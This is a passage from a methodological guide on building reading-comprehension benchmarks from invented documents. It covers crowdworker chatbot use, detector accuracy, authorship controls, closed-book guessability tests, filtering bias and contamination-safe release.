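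| Sehgal and colleagues | All kinds of studies, Prolific | Donated ChatGPT histories | 1.0% of submissions |

The 1% is the best measured of these figures, but a benchmark builder shouldn't rely on it. It averages over all kinds of tasks, many of which involve ticking boxes, and Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks. They also counted only ChatGPT, although about three quarters of the workers regularly used another AI service too. Writing a 1,000-word document is more like summarising an abstract than ticking boxes, and Veselovsky and colleagues chose that summarising task because it is laborious for a person and easy for a model.

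The detector Pangram flagged 0.7% of participants who wrote fewer than 50 words and 18.7% of those who wrote more than 200. Chatbot use may be easier to detect in long texts, or people who use a chatbot may submit longer texts. Either way, the overall figure of 6.1% is probably too low for long documents.

Some professional data workers also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed contractors who review and improve ChatGPT's answers. Employers had dismissed several people for using AI, and one contractor called it the surest way to lose the job. Mercor, which supplies such workers, bans language models in its contracts and removes anyone it catches using them.

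Elsewhere, workers who break a ban on AI usually still get paid. Researchers on Prolific paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified. For 60 of these submissions, the study's instructions visibly prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all 60.

A small number of writers produce most of the AI-assisted work. Although 68% of the workers whose histories Sehgal and colleagues examined had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the share of submissions that were assisted would have been 0.4% instead of 1.0%. The same proportion of a team of 85 writers would be about four people, each writing around 200 documents. The builder therefore needs to know who wrote each document and to check every writer early on, instead of sampling documents at random.

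### What a detector can establish

Detectors have improved a good deal since Monteiro and colleagues ran theirs, at least on text written entirely by a model. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* cites a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a false-negative rate of 0.34% for Pangram 4. At that false-positive rate, a search through all of RepLiQA would wrongly flag fewer than one document on average. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but the error rates rose, especially for Pangram, when the label "mixed" also counted as a detection. The admissions essays could not be used to measure how often the detectors miss machine-written text, because nobody knows which later applicants used a chatbot.

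Older detection methods do worse, and their accuracy falls sharply when a model has edited human writing. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six, including Fast-DetectGPT, and reported AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing would give 0.5. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.79 to 0.88 on answers that a model had written outright and 0.64 to 0.74 on human answers that a model had polished. It scored 0.44 to 0.62 on answers from an AI agent imitating a particular respondent. These were short survey answers, and a long article gives a detector more text to analyse.

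Polishing does limited harm to a reading test, because a person still invented the facts. It is much worse if a writer asks a chatbot for a plot, a cast and some figures, then writes the article by hand. Other models might then guess the answers, just as they guessed NeoQA's, and a detector that examines wording can't catch the problem because the prose is human.

The risk of a false accusation also depends on who is writing. *Who Wrote This* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. When the experimenters used AI to improve the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. Schnell cautions that the finding may not hold for current detectors. Still, a builder who hires writers in a country where English is often a second language should test a detector on work they wrote under supervision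 before trusting it.

Benchmarks in other languages already face this problem. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026) evaluated freely downloadable detectors on Kazakh text. One flagged 81.4% of human passages as machine-written and, on average, ranked human text as more machine-like than machine text.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false accusations. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and a detector called Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same page in 5,278 cases, almost exactly the number expected if their mistakes were independent. That is 0.3% of the pages, and the same rate on RepLiQA would falsely flag about 54 documents. A second detector helps less with catching machine-written texts that the first missed, because the two tend to have difficulty with the same texts.

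The internal guidance that Cox obtained goes further and forbids reviewers to use detectors, which it describes as unreliable. It tells them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than a single clue. The guidance seems too strict for the best current detectors, but sensible as a rule about dismissing people. A benchmark builder can use a detector to decide which documents to examine first, but should have other evidence before refusing to pay a writer.

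### Controls on authorship

The easiest control is to ask writers not to use language models. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a direct request reduced use, whereas asking people to summarise "in your own words" had no clear effect. When they combined the direct request with showing the abstract as an image, which makes copying harder, estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. In Xu and Malkin's Prolific survey, suspected use fell from 8% to zero after a similar request, but with 50 people in each group, this could have been chance.

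Asking writers afterwards whether they used a chatbot is less useful. Veselovsky and colleagues found strong signs of chatbot use by 31 people, only 11 of whom admitted it. Admissions are worth having anyway, and writers are more likely to make them if they will still be paid.

An edit history can show whether an article grew sentence by sentence, with revisions and deletions, or appeared all at once. Builders can get one by having writers work in an online editor that saves every change. RepLiQA's writers used Word, but the vendor delivered PDFs and the Word files are no longer available, so this evidence is gone. Xu and Malkin looked for participants who copied a survey question and then pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. One pasted text still included the words "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's interface.

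Recording pasting is better than blocking it. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were low quality, and another 13.7% had no keystroke data, probably because participants had tampered with the page. Veselovsky and colleagues say that blocking pasting removes one of the best signs of chatbot use.

The main weakness of edit histories is that a writer can retype a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin see little reason for anyone to do this in a short survey, because it would save no time, but it would save time on a long document. Someone who types 40 words a minute can copy 1,000 words in 25 minutes, far less time than it takes to compose them. The history would then show steady typing with few corrections, which is suspicious but not proof. Xu and Malkin also found that Claude's browser agent filled in forms without triggering paste events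 or normal keyboard events, so a document with no recorded typing also needs an explanation.

Supervised sessions give stronger evidence of human authorship. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory or supervised online work when human authorship is crucial, and one of their respondents prefers a small in-house group with random checks. Xu and Malkin mention screen recording and locked-down browsers, like those used for exams, though they tested neither. Some data companies already monitor their workers. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article about people who train AI, one writer had to install monitoring software before starting work for Mercor. But a monitored writer can still consult a phone, and constant surveillance will put off some of the writers a builder would most like to hire.

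A reasonable compromise is to supervise each writer's first few documents. This trains the writer and gives the builder samples of known origin to compare with later work. Wang and colleagues built a simple method that uses such samples. From as few as five genuine responses to a survey, it estimates how much people's answers vary in length, how many optional questions they skip and how closely they stick to the question. On the imitation agents, it raised the average AUROC from 0.61, for the best existing detector in each setting, to 0.75. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of people, it caught only 27.7% of the agents. A builder could use it to choose whose work to examine, but would have to adapt the measures from surveys to articles.

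A fixed fee per document rewards writers for finishing quickly. Paying by the hour, with a modest daily target, removes most of that incentive, although a dishonest writer can still generate an article in a minute and bill for several hours. Completion time is a poor guide to honesty. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed language-model use, 28 relied on unusually fast work as a sign of it. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, people who admitted using a model finished about a fifth faster. But in Xu and Malkin's surveys, suspected users were slower, taking a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

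Searching for tell-tale strings takes almost no effort. The two patterns that Monteiro and colleagues used would have worked equally well on the first delivery, when the vendor could still have replaced the documents and questioned the writers. A builder should search every delivery for brackets, Markdown and phrases such as "as requested" or "intentionally omitted", then have someone read the matches, since 21 of the 198 documents with square brackets were false positives. The search catches only careless writers, and it will catch fewer of them if they learn which strings to avoid. This is why, under the guidance that Cox obtained, reviewers should not explain their suspicions.

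Spot interviews have less evidence behind them but may be the only check on where the ideas came from. The day after delivery, an editor phones the writer and asks, for example, why the councillor in the story changed sides or what other ending the writer considered. People who made up a story can usually talk about it. But a cheat can reread the text before the call, and an honest writer who has produced 150 documents may have forgotten the details of a recent one, so a poor interview should lead to a closer look rather than dismissal.

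Some machine-written documents may get through despite these controls. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 57% of the researchers who had noticed such text excluded it, and 27% kept some of it with a label. Replacing a doubtful document is simplest before the benchmark is public. After release, labelling it is better, because deleting it would leave earlier and later models scored on different tests. Monteiro and colleagues left the irregular documents in RepLiQA but listed many of their identifiers, so users can exclude those and check whether the scores change.

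### An instruction sheet

In the safest design, a program draws the key facts at random and gives them to the writer, so that undetected cheating does less harm. The sheet below is written for a builder who uses this design, saves the shortened text shown to question annotators, records which writer produced each document, and has highlighted the drawn facts.

Everyone working on the benchmark should be told that it measures whether a computer program can read a text that is new to it. They should not use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or similar tools to get ideas, draft, translate or reword, though the editor's spelling checker is fine. Anyone who has used such a tool should say so; they are still paid, by the hour, and the piece is replaced. Writers work in an online editor that saves every change, and they add a comment to explain where any pasted text came from. Each writer receives a card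 listing eight facts, such as a date, a sum of money or a decision, and uses all of them exactly as given, spread through the document. Writers invent every person, place and organisation, search for each name together with its role, and change any that match a real one. They keep general facts true, such as how a vaccine works, looking them up if necessary, but invent who, when, how much and why. The document needs no conclusion, but it must contain no blanks, brackets or notes to the editor. An editor may phone the writer the next day to talk about the piece. Question annotators see part of a document and write three questions about highlighted facts and two about things that part leaves unexplained. Each question should name the person, place or event so that a reader could find the right document, without hinting at the answer or asking something a well-informed person could answer without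 the document. Answer annotators use only the document, even if they think it is wrong, give the shortest full answer ("£13", not "The clinic charges £13") and copy the paragraph that supports it. If they cannot find the answer, they search for the main words of the question before writing "not in the document", and a colleague checks without seeing what they wrote. Checkers read the finished file to the last line and make sure that each question belongs to its document. They reject documents for contradictions, real names, blanks or false general facts, but not for telling an untrue story. If they suspect that a program wrote something, they send it to the editor with the writer's other recent work, without telling the writer.

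## Testing whether the questions need the document

To find out whether models can guess the answers, the builder has to put the questions to them without the document. A person checking a question can see whether its wording gives the answer away, but not what a language model would guess. Glockner and colleagues, for example, found no obvious clues in the NeoQA questions that GPT-4 Turbo had guessed correctly. The open-book score does not reveal guessing either.

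### Running the closed-book test

The builder gives every question to several strong models from different developers, withholds the document, and marks the replies the same way as in the real test. The builder then compares each score with a baseline, the score a model that knew nothing would get. On multiple-choice questions, the baseline is one divided by the number of options. On free-form questions, it should be close to zero for exact match but higher for recall, because unrelated sentences share common words. The builder can estimate it by marking each reply against the reference answer to a different question. Submitting the question itself as the reply gives another baseline, since annotators often repeat the question's words in the answer.

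An annotator then reads every question that a model answered correctly without the document and looks for the reason. If the wording contains a clue, the annotator removes it. If general knowledge is enough, the annotator asks about an invented detail instead. If the annotator can't find a reason, it is better to change the document. A program draws a new date, amount or name at random, and the builder replaces the old one wherever it appears. The builder drops only the questions that nobody can repair, then runs the test again, because a rewritten question can contain a new clue.

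The prompt affects what this test can find. Monteiro and colleagues, testing RepLiQA, told the model to output "UNANSWERABLE" if it did not know the answer. In *RECON*, a benchmark of 1,604 questions about invented case files, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) likewise told models to abstain unless they were confident. This instruction is reasonable for finding out what a model has memorised, but a cautious model will then abstain on questions it could have guessed correctly. The closed-book prompt in *GACC-Bench* (2026) asks for a complete answer from the model's existing knowledge and the question itself, and does not mention abstaining. A builder looking for guessable questions should use a similar prompt.

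### RepLiQA without its documents

In 2024, Monteiro and colleagues ran six models closed-book on the first part of RepLiQA, leaving out the unanswerable questions. They also ran the models on TriviaQA. The figures below are percentages, and only the last column comes from a run with the documents.

| Model | RepLiQA exact match | RepLiQA recall | TriviaQA recall | TriviaQA recall with the document |
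|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 8.6 | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 34.7 | 82.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.6 | 16.8 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 19.4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.1 | 26.5 | 88.1 | 86.8 |
| Mistral Small | 0.3 | 23.2 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

GPT-4o did better on TriviaQA without the documents than with them, which Monteiro and colleagues attribute to distracting information in the text. On RepLiQA, without the documents, it almost never matched the reference answer. This is good evidence that the models of 2024 had not learned RepLiQA's facts, but it does not apply to models trained after the dataset's release.

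GPT-3.5 had a recall of 34.7 but a precision of only 8.1, which means its replies were roughly four times as long as the reference answers. Long replies match some words by accident, so this recall is less worrying than it would be for short replies. GPT-4o's precision (15.6) was higher than its recall, so its replies were mostly shorter than the reference answers. Some were probably refusals, which score zero.

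Accidental matches explain only part of this, because some of the questions are guessable. Monteiro and colleagues print three that GPT-3.5 answered with high recall. One asks what the Banshee in countryside folklore is an omen of, and the reference answer is "Death". The Banshee is a real figure in Irish folklore, so the question can be answered without the document. GPT-3.5's rambling reply called the specifics unclear but mentioned "death or misfortune", and the word "death" was enough for full recall. Another is the question about what Dr Moreno noted on lack of sleep. Dr Moreno is invented, but the link between poor sleep and depression or anxiety is common medical knowledge, and GPT-3.5 named both conditions in a paragraph of general advice. The last is the pogo-stick question, which gives its answer away. GPT-3.5 made up a feat of jumping over twenty people and still used both words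 of the reference answer.

None of these replies suggests a leak. Monteiro and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate high recall, so the examples don't show how common such questions are. A builder could find out by marking closed-book replies for meaning. GACC-Bench instructs a language model to accept a reply only if it contains everything the question asks for and has no material error. The Moreno reply might well pass, which would correctly identify the question as guessable. The pogo-stick reply should fail because of the invented feat, but its question is just as faulty. Someone should therefore also read the replies that score high on recall but fail on meaning.

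### Correcting for lucky guesses

On multiple-choice questions, even a model that knows nothing gets some answers right. Let *c* be the closed-book accuracy and *k* the number of options, and suppose that the model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Then

c = s + (1 − s) ÷ k

Solving for *s* gives the correction for guessing:

s = (c − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

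Corrected for random guessing, GPT-4 Turbo's 53.6% on NeoQA's four-option questions becomes (0.536 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.38. A model that could answer 38% of the questions and picked at random on the rest would score 53.6% on average.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all four options, which GPT-4 Turbo probably did not do. A model that knows none of the answers but can always rule out two options will score 50%, which the formula turns into 0.33. The corrected score of 0.38 is therefore safer to read as a position on a scale from chance (0) to perfect (1) than as the share of questions to remove. It is also imprecise. With a sample of 250 questions, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 47% to 60%, or 0.30 to 0.46 after correction.

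Moharir and colleagues build the same correction into the marking. On RECON's six-option questions with one right answer, a correct choice earns 1 point, a wrong choice loses 0.2, and abstaining scores zero. With k options, the penalty is 1 ÷ (k − 1). If a model answers every question, its average mark equals the corrected score. Random guessing and abstaining both have an expected mark of zero, so the builder can compare a model that often abstains with one that always guesses.

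### CL-bench without its documents

Dou and colleagues removed the documents from 1,000 randomly chosen CL-bench tasks and gave the tasks to GPT-5.1. It solved 0.9%, compared with 23.7% on the full benchmark with documents. Because a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every rubric, GPT-5.1 could have passed many rubrics without the documents and still solved only 0.9% of the tasks.

If every task had 17 rubrics, which is about the average, and a model had the same independent chance *p* of passing each one, it would solve a share p¹⁷ of the tasks. GPT-5.1's result of 0.9% without the documents then corresponds to a *p* of about 0.76, and the 23.7% with them to about 0.92. On these assumptions, the documents would have raised the pass rate on individual rubrics from 76% to 92%, a much smaller proportional increase than the one in tasks solved.

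GPT-5.1's real closed-book pass rate is probably well below 76%. An answer based on a wrong idea tends to fail several rubrics at once, and some tasks have far fewer than 17 rubrics, so a model could solve the same share of tasks with a lower pass rate. Many rubrics also check house rules that the user's request does not mention. The calculation shows only that the published 0.9% is not enough to tell whether the questions need the document.

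Scoring each rubric separately could show which criteria a model can meet without the document. This would take little extra work, since the marking prompt already makes GPT-5.1 record a "yes" or "no" for each rubric before giving the overall mark. The *Star Wars* budget is one candidate, and others may be matters of habit, such as stating the units of a result. Some of these are reasonable requirements, so the builder can keep them but should count them separately from the rubrics that a model passes only with the document.

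Reporting the closed-book score by type of document would also help, since models may know far more about CL-bench's public documents than about its invented ones. The marks would need checking too. Human reviewers found GPT-5.1's marking of 100 solutions more than 90% accurate, but a small share of mistaken passes distorts the score more when few answers deserve to pass.

### Asking each question with and without the document

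A closed-book run can find questions that are too easy to guess, but not questions that are impossible to answer. For *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 1,500 documents about invented events and 7,500 questions about them. To check for both problems, they had it attempt every question "blind", with only the question, and "informed", with the document as well. They removed exact duplicates and questions that it had answered correctly blind, which left 3,036.

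They used only the blind result for filtering, but the two attempts together tell a builder more about what to do with a question.

| Without the document | With the document | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The question needs the document | Keep it |
| Right | Right | The answer is guessable or already known | Rewrite it |
| Wrong | Wrong | The question is hard, or the reference answer is faulty | Have a person answer it, and keep it if sound |
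| Right | Wrong | The guess was lucky, or the passage is confusing | Check the passage and the reference answer |

A builder should not automatically drop the questions that a model gets wrong both with and without the document, because they include the hardest sound questions. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) also includes a condition in which the model sees only the relevant evidence. If a model fails with the whole document but succeeds with the right paragraph, it had trouble finding the answer. If it fails even with the paragraph, the question or the reference answer may be at fault. RepLiQA's answer annotators copied out the supporting paragraphs, so anyone can run this check on it.

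The closed-book test has to be repeated if the question format changes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues converted their filtered questions to multiple choice with four options, mostly by using answers to other questions as the wrong options. Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained on the documents, got about 31% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Across 3,036 questions, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the borrowed options didn't fit the type of answer the question called for. One question asks who left instructions for building a steeple, and the options are "William Linton", "Western and Eastern", "The Source" and what looks like the title of a book.

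Most people would pick William Linton, but the model's first choice was "The Source". A model's failure therefore doesn't prove a question is sound, and someone should read a sample of both the questions the models got wrong and those they got right. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later had GPT-5 mini write a new set of wrong options, and recorded four blind and four informed attempts at each question. Repeating the attempts with the options reordered is an easy way to identify choices that depend only on an option's position.

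### How filtering can bias the test

If several models take the closed-book test, the builder has to decide how many must answer a question correctly before it counts as guessable. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark of questions about full-length novels, removes a question if any one of its models answers it without the book. The highest closed-book score on the final benchmark was still 11.7%. For RECON, Moharir and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and removed a question if at least two got it right. This removed 190 of the 1,604 questions, or 11.8%.

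Strict rules remove many good multiple-choice questions. If three models guess independently and at random among four options, at least one will be right on 58% of the questions, and at least two on 16%. Deleting every question that at least one model gets right would therefore remove more than half the test without making it any less guessable. This is another reason to inspect questions that models answer correctly without the document, rather than remove them automatically.

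Filtering against a single model also favours every other model. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and that models A and B can each guess 100 of them, 50 of which are the same. With the document, each model correctly answers 80% of the questions it cannot guess, so each scores 82% overall. The builder then removes the 100 questions that A can guess. A has no guessable questions left and scores 80% on the remaining 900. B can still guess 50 of them, gets 80% of the other 850, and scores 81.1%. B now appears to be the better reader, although the two models read equally well.

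The bias can be larger if A, without the document, gives high probability to wrong answers on the remaining questions. The document then has to shift A away from those answers, while B may not favour them in the first place. The same can happen to models related to A, since they tend to make similar guesses.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found this kind of bias with an older, harsher method, which removes examples a chosen model gets right under ordinary test conditions. Stronger filtering models made the test harder for every model. Models built on the same pretrained base as the filtering model lost the most, and all but the weakest of these fell several places in the ranking. A closed-book filter removes fewer questions and for a better reason, so its effect should be smaller, but the mechanism is the same. *Which population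 does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) notes that the 2021 result could also have arisen because scores moved closer to chance, where small differences can easily reorder models. It classes scoring models on items chosen with their own outputs as circular analysis.

Circularity also makes the closed-book score unreliable as evidence that the filter worked. After filtering, GPT-5.1 answered only 4.1% of RECON's questions correctly without the case files. Moharir and colleagues rightly call their closed-book results biased downwards, because they had removed many of the questions that the three models could answer. To show that a filter has worked, the builder needs a closed-book score from a model that was not used in the filtering, preferably from a developer with no models on the panel.

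The best way to avoid favouring or penalising particular models is to repair questions instead of selecting them. Repair replaces a fact with one a program draws at random, whereas selection keeps a fact because one model failed to guess it. Where repair is impossible, the builder can follow *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, which keeps the questions that models answered closed-book in a separate group so that users can compare rankings with and without them.

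OenoBench also shows why people should review the models' judgements about which questions need the source. Its builders at first capped the share of closed-book questions at 25%, but raised the cap to 50% after finding that their panel of models judged more questions solvable without the source than people did. A natural explanation is that the models remember more about wine. If the documents were invented, such a difference would be a warning, because models can guess things that people can't. OenoBench also skips the closed-book check while generating the hardest questions, on the assumption that they need the source. This is less worth copying, because a model may easily answer a question that people find hard.

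### Searching the web for names and phrases

A builder can also look for the text itself with *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a search engine for 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile, a filtered web collection called DCLM-baseline, and three web crawls from early 2025. Its compressed index is 44% of the size of the text. Anyone can use it online to count how often an exact phrase occurs and to retrieve the documents that contain it.

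Xu and colleagues measure contamination by cutting a test item into overlapping 50-character strings, each starting one word after the last, and calculating the share that occur anywhere in the collection. They call the item clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. For reading tests, they search for the passage instead of the question, so the method finds leaked documents.

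They applied it to 24 benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, 40.1% of the SQuAD passages they sampled and 27.7% of the questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, were dirty. SQuAD's share was 2.7% in one of the 2025 crawls but 33.0% in another, so a single clean crawl is poor evidence that a text is absent from the web. New tests can also become contaminated quickly. None of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was dirty in the older collections, but three were dirty in a 2025 crawl.

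A question can be dirty even if its answer hasn't leaked. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items. In the first of those crawls, 58% appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format, and 30.2% appeared without any answer. About 3% were false positives, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue.

For invented documents, the builder should run the search before release, when there should be no matches. Long matching strings may mean that a writer copied something. Names are too short for the 50-character method, so the builder searches for each one whole. The index cannot efficiently find two phrases in the same document, so to check a name together with a role, as with the nurse in the clinic notice, the builder has to retrieve the pages with the name and read them. The search is also case-sensitive and misses small changes in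 wording, so it helps to try several versions.

A text search and a closed-book run fail in different ways. The search misses a fact that another page states in different words, and it covers public collections, which may differ from a model's training data. A closed-book run, in which the model answers without the document, can reveal such a fact, but it may miss a text that appeared only once in the training data and that the model cannot recall. A question about the Banshee would pass a search for its exact wording but fail the closed-book test.

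### Repeating the test with newer models

The builder should repeat the closed-book run whenever a much stronger model appears, because better general knowledge and better guesses can make an old question answerable without the document. Before the benchmark is released, a model that newly answers a question has almost always guessed. After release, a leak is also possible. The builder can rewrite a guessable question for the next version, but needs new documents after a leak.

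In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested ways of telling whether a model has memorised a particular question. They took 600 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, trained it on 300 of them, and checked whether each method could identify those 300. They did this with four models and two benchmarks.

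The simplest method keeps only the last seven words of a question and flags it if the model still answers correctly. Its F1 scores were 51% to 71%. Flagging all 600 questions would have scored 67%, and the method scored lower than that in half of the eight experiments. Another method flags a question if the model assigns a higher probability to the options in their original order than in any other. The version that compares the options two at a time scored 83% to 97%, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which many developers do not provide.

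The most practical method has the model write out the answer options and flags the question if the model reproduces at least one closely enough. It scored 82% to 88% on MMLU and 96% to 100% on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a text. It should suit invented documents particularly well, because a model might guess that a councillor changed sides over a road scheme but is unlikely to guess the exact wording of three wrong explanations. However, Hidayat and colleagues trained each model on the leaked questions ten times, so the method will probably miss many questions that a model has seen only once.

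## Releasing the test without training the next models on it

A closed-book check on commercial models sends every question to the companies that will train the next models. An open-book run also sends the documents, and if a hosted model grades the replies, its developer receives the reference answers too. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) point out that a test stops being unknown to a company the first time someone runs it through that company's interface, because most providers at the time reserved the right to train on what users sent. A provider can't tell that a request belongs to an unpublished benchmark, so it may train on the request even if it wants to keep test data out of training. Jacovi and colleagues also count a model as contaminated if it learned from the outputs or weights of a contaminated one, so contamination can spread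 to other developers' models.

Monteiro and colleagues applied the same standard to their own experiments. They tested 18 models on part of RepLiQA through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers, so they treat that part as possibly leaked from late May 2024, about two weeks before they published it. They had sent ten documents to online models as early as January, and put all ten in the same part to keep the rest of the dataset clean.

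Jacovi and colleagues recommend refusing to test a hosted model unless its provider agrees to exclude the data from training. In 2023, OpenAI offered this for some API requests but not for conversations on the ChatGPT website. It therefore makes sense for builders to run early checks with open models on their own computers, and to use commercial models only under an exclusion agreement or on the part of the test they will publish first.

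### Five releases and a leakage gap

Monteiro and colleagues divided RepLiQA into five splits, or equivalent portions, by assigning documents at random within each topic. They announced the following schedule.

| Split | Documents | Questions | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,591 | 17,955 | 12 June 2024 |
| 1 | 3,591 | 17,955 | 9 December 2024 |
| 2 | 3,591 | 17,955 | 10 February 2025 |
| 3 | 3,591 | 17,955 | 14 April 2025 |
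| 4 | 3,590 | 17,950 | 9 June 2025 |

Monteiro and colleagues advise anyone who can test on only one split to use the latest. For those who can test on two, they recommend split 0 and the latest. They call the score on split 0 minus the score on the latest split the leakage gap.

Suppose a model finished training in October 2024 and someone tests it in January 2025, when splits 0 and 1 are public. Its recall is 68 on split 0 and 61 on split 1, a leakage gap of 7 points. A model trained before June 2024 should score about the same on both. In the published results, the standard error of recall on one split was at most 0.28 points, which makes the standard error of a difference about 0.4, so a gap below 0.8 points could easily be chance. A gap of 7 would be strong evidence that split 0, or something derived from it, was in the training data.

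Suppose another model finishes training in 2026, when all five splits have been public for months, and has memorised them equally well. It scores 68 on every split, so its leakage gap is zero, the same as for a model that has seen none of them. The gap can rule out a leak only if at least one split is newer than the model's training data. Under this schedule, it can't do so for any model with a training cutoff much later than June 2025. A positive gap would still be a sign of leakage in those models, since split 0 has had the most time to spread.

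Monteiro and colleagues tested models only on split 0, so they had no gap to report, and nobody else seems to have published one. Two months between releases is also short compared with the time needed to develop a model. A builder with five splits could release one a year instead.

### What a model learns from leaked documents

The leakage gap relies on the assumption that training on split 0 does not help a model with the other splits. An experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They continued training Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 95% ordinary web text and 5% invented documents from FictionalQA. The models did not train on the questions, but they became better at answering the multiple-choice versions without being shown the documents. Larger models improved more. Training on the web text alone brought no improvement.

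In one version of the experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues withheld all documents on one third of the invented events from training. Accuracy also rose on questions about those events, only slightly less than on questions about the others. The models may have learned the general pattern of GPT-4o's inventions, and the events may overlap more than intended. The researchers could not separate these explanations from the learning of individual facts.

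If the same thing happened with RepLiQA, the leakage gap would underestimate how much the leak raised scores. In the example above, the model might have scored 58 on both splits without the leak. Training on split 0 would then have raised its score there by 10 points, to 68, and its score on split 1 by 3, to 61. The gap would be only 7 points, and the score on the supposedly clean split would also be too high.

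Models improved most when the leaked text was in varied styles, such as news articles and blog posts, and least when it was structured lists of the same facts, although they memorised most of the lists. Summaries and discussions of a benchmark may therefore do more harm than another copy of the file.

These experiments used a much higher concentration of invented text than a real leak would produce. RepLiQA contains about 17 million words, or roughly 23 million tokens, about a millionth of the 22 trillion tokens the K2 Team used to train a model. A model would probably learn few of the facts from a single copy, but developers may collect several copies and rephrase them.

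Testers should also calculate the leakage gap on closed-book scores. A model that has the document can find many of the answers there, so memorisation raises its score less. Closed-book scores can also reveal a leak of all five splits. The models of 2024 almost never matched the reference answers exactly on split 0, so a model that often did so on every split would be suspect even if its gap were zero.

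### Keeping part of the test private

A builder can keep the comparison useful by never publishing one portion of the test. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Atlas* with 1,000 tasks that require a model to use external tools, such as a search engine or a database. They split the tasks at random into public and private halves and tested 20 models on both. Nineteen models did better on the public half, and the public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for the open models.

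Bandi and colleagues warn that these gaps are a reason to look more closely, not direct evidence of memorisation or contamination, partly because there are few models and the groups are uneven. Each half also has only 500 tasks. If a model would pass 70% of tasks of this kind, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a gap of 5 could be chance. The 19 positive gaps are not independent evidence either, because every model took the same tasks. If the public half happened to be easier, nearly all the gaps would be positive without any leak.

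A builder can separate difficulty from leakage by also testing models trained before the release. If they also score 5 points higher on the public half, that half is probably about 5 points easier. If a newer model's gap is larger, only the excess over 5 points needs another explanation.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that holding a test back prevents only the leak of its own items. The source documents or the facts in them can still leak, and a model may recognise a familiar pattern of problem or find the answer during the test. Invented documents have no older sources to leak, so a private set of them is safer than a private set of real documents. But a model can still become familiar with the pattern, as the FictionalQA results on missing events suggest.

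To detect this, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of changes in advance, such as new names and numbers, and reporting the score before and after them. This is easy with invented documents and still works when every split is public. The builder could change the clinic's late-cancellation charge from £13 to £17 throughout the notice. If a model given the new notice still answers £13, it has probably memorised the old notice.

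Private tests are harder to run because outsiders have to submit their models to whoever holds the questions, and many don't. Jacovi and colleagues checked five leaderboards with hidden answers and found, on average, 4.2 models whose developers had used the dataset without submitting results. Hiding only the answers leaves the documents and questions on the web, where a developer who doesn't realise they belong to a test might collect them and pay annotators to answer the questions.

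### Encrypted files, licences and marker strings

Each protection has a different cost for other researchers.

| Protection | What it stops | What it does not stop | What other researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Training on later splits before their release | Training on them afterwards | Early access to later splits |
| Encrypted file with a published password | Collection by automatic crawlers | Copying by anyone who opens the file | Easy browsing |
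| No-derivatives licence | Lawful reposting without the encryption | Copying by people who ignore the licence | The right to share corrections or translations |
| Marker string | Training by developers who filter for it | Training on copies without the string | Almost nothing |
| Private set | Collection from the web | Exposure through a model's interface | The chance to inspect the questions |
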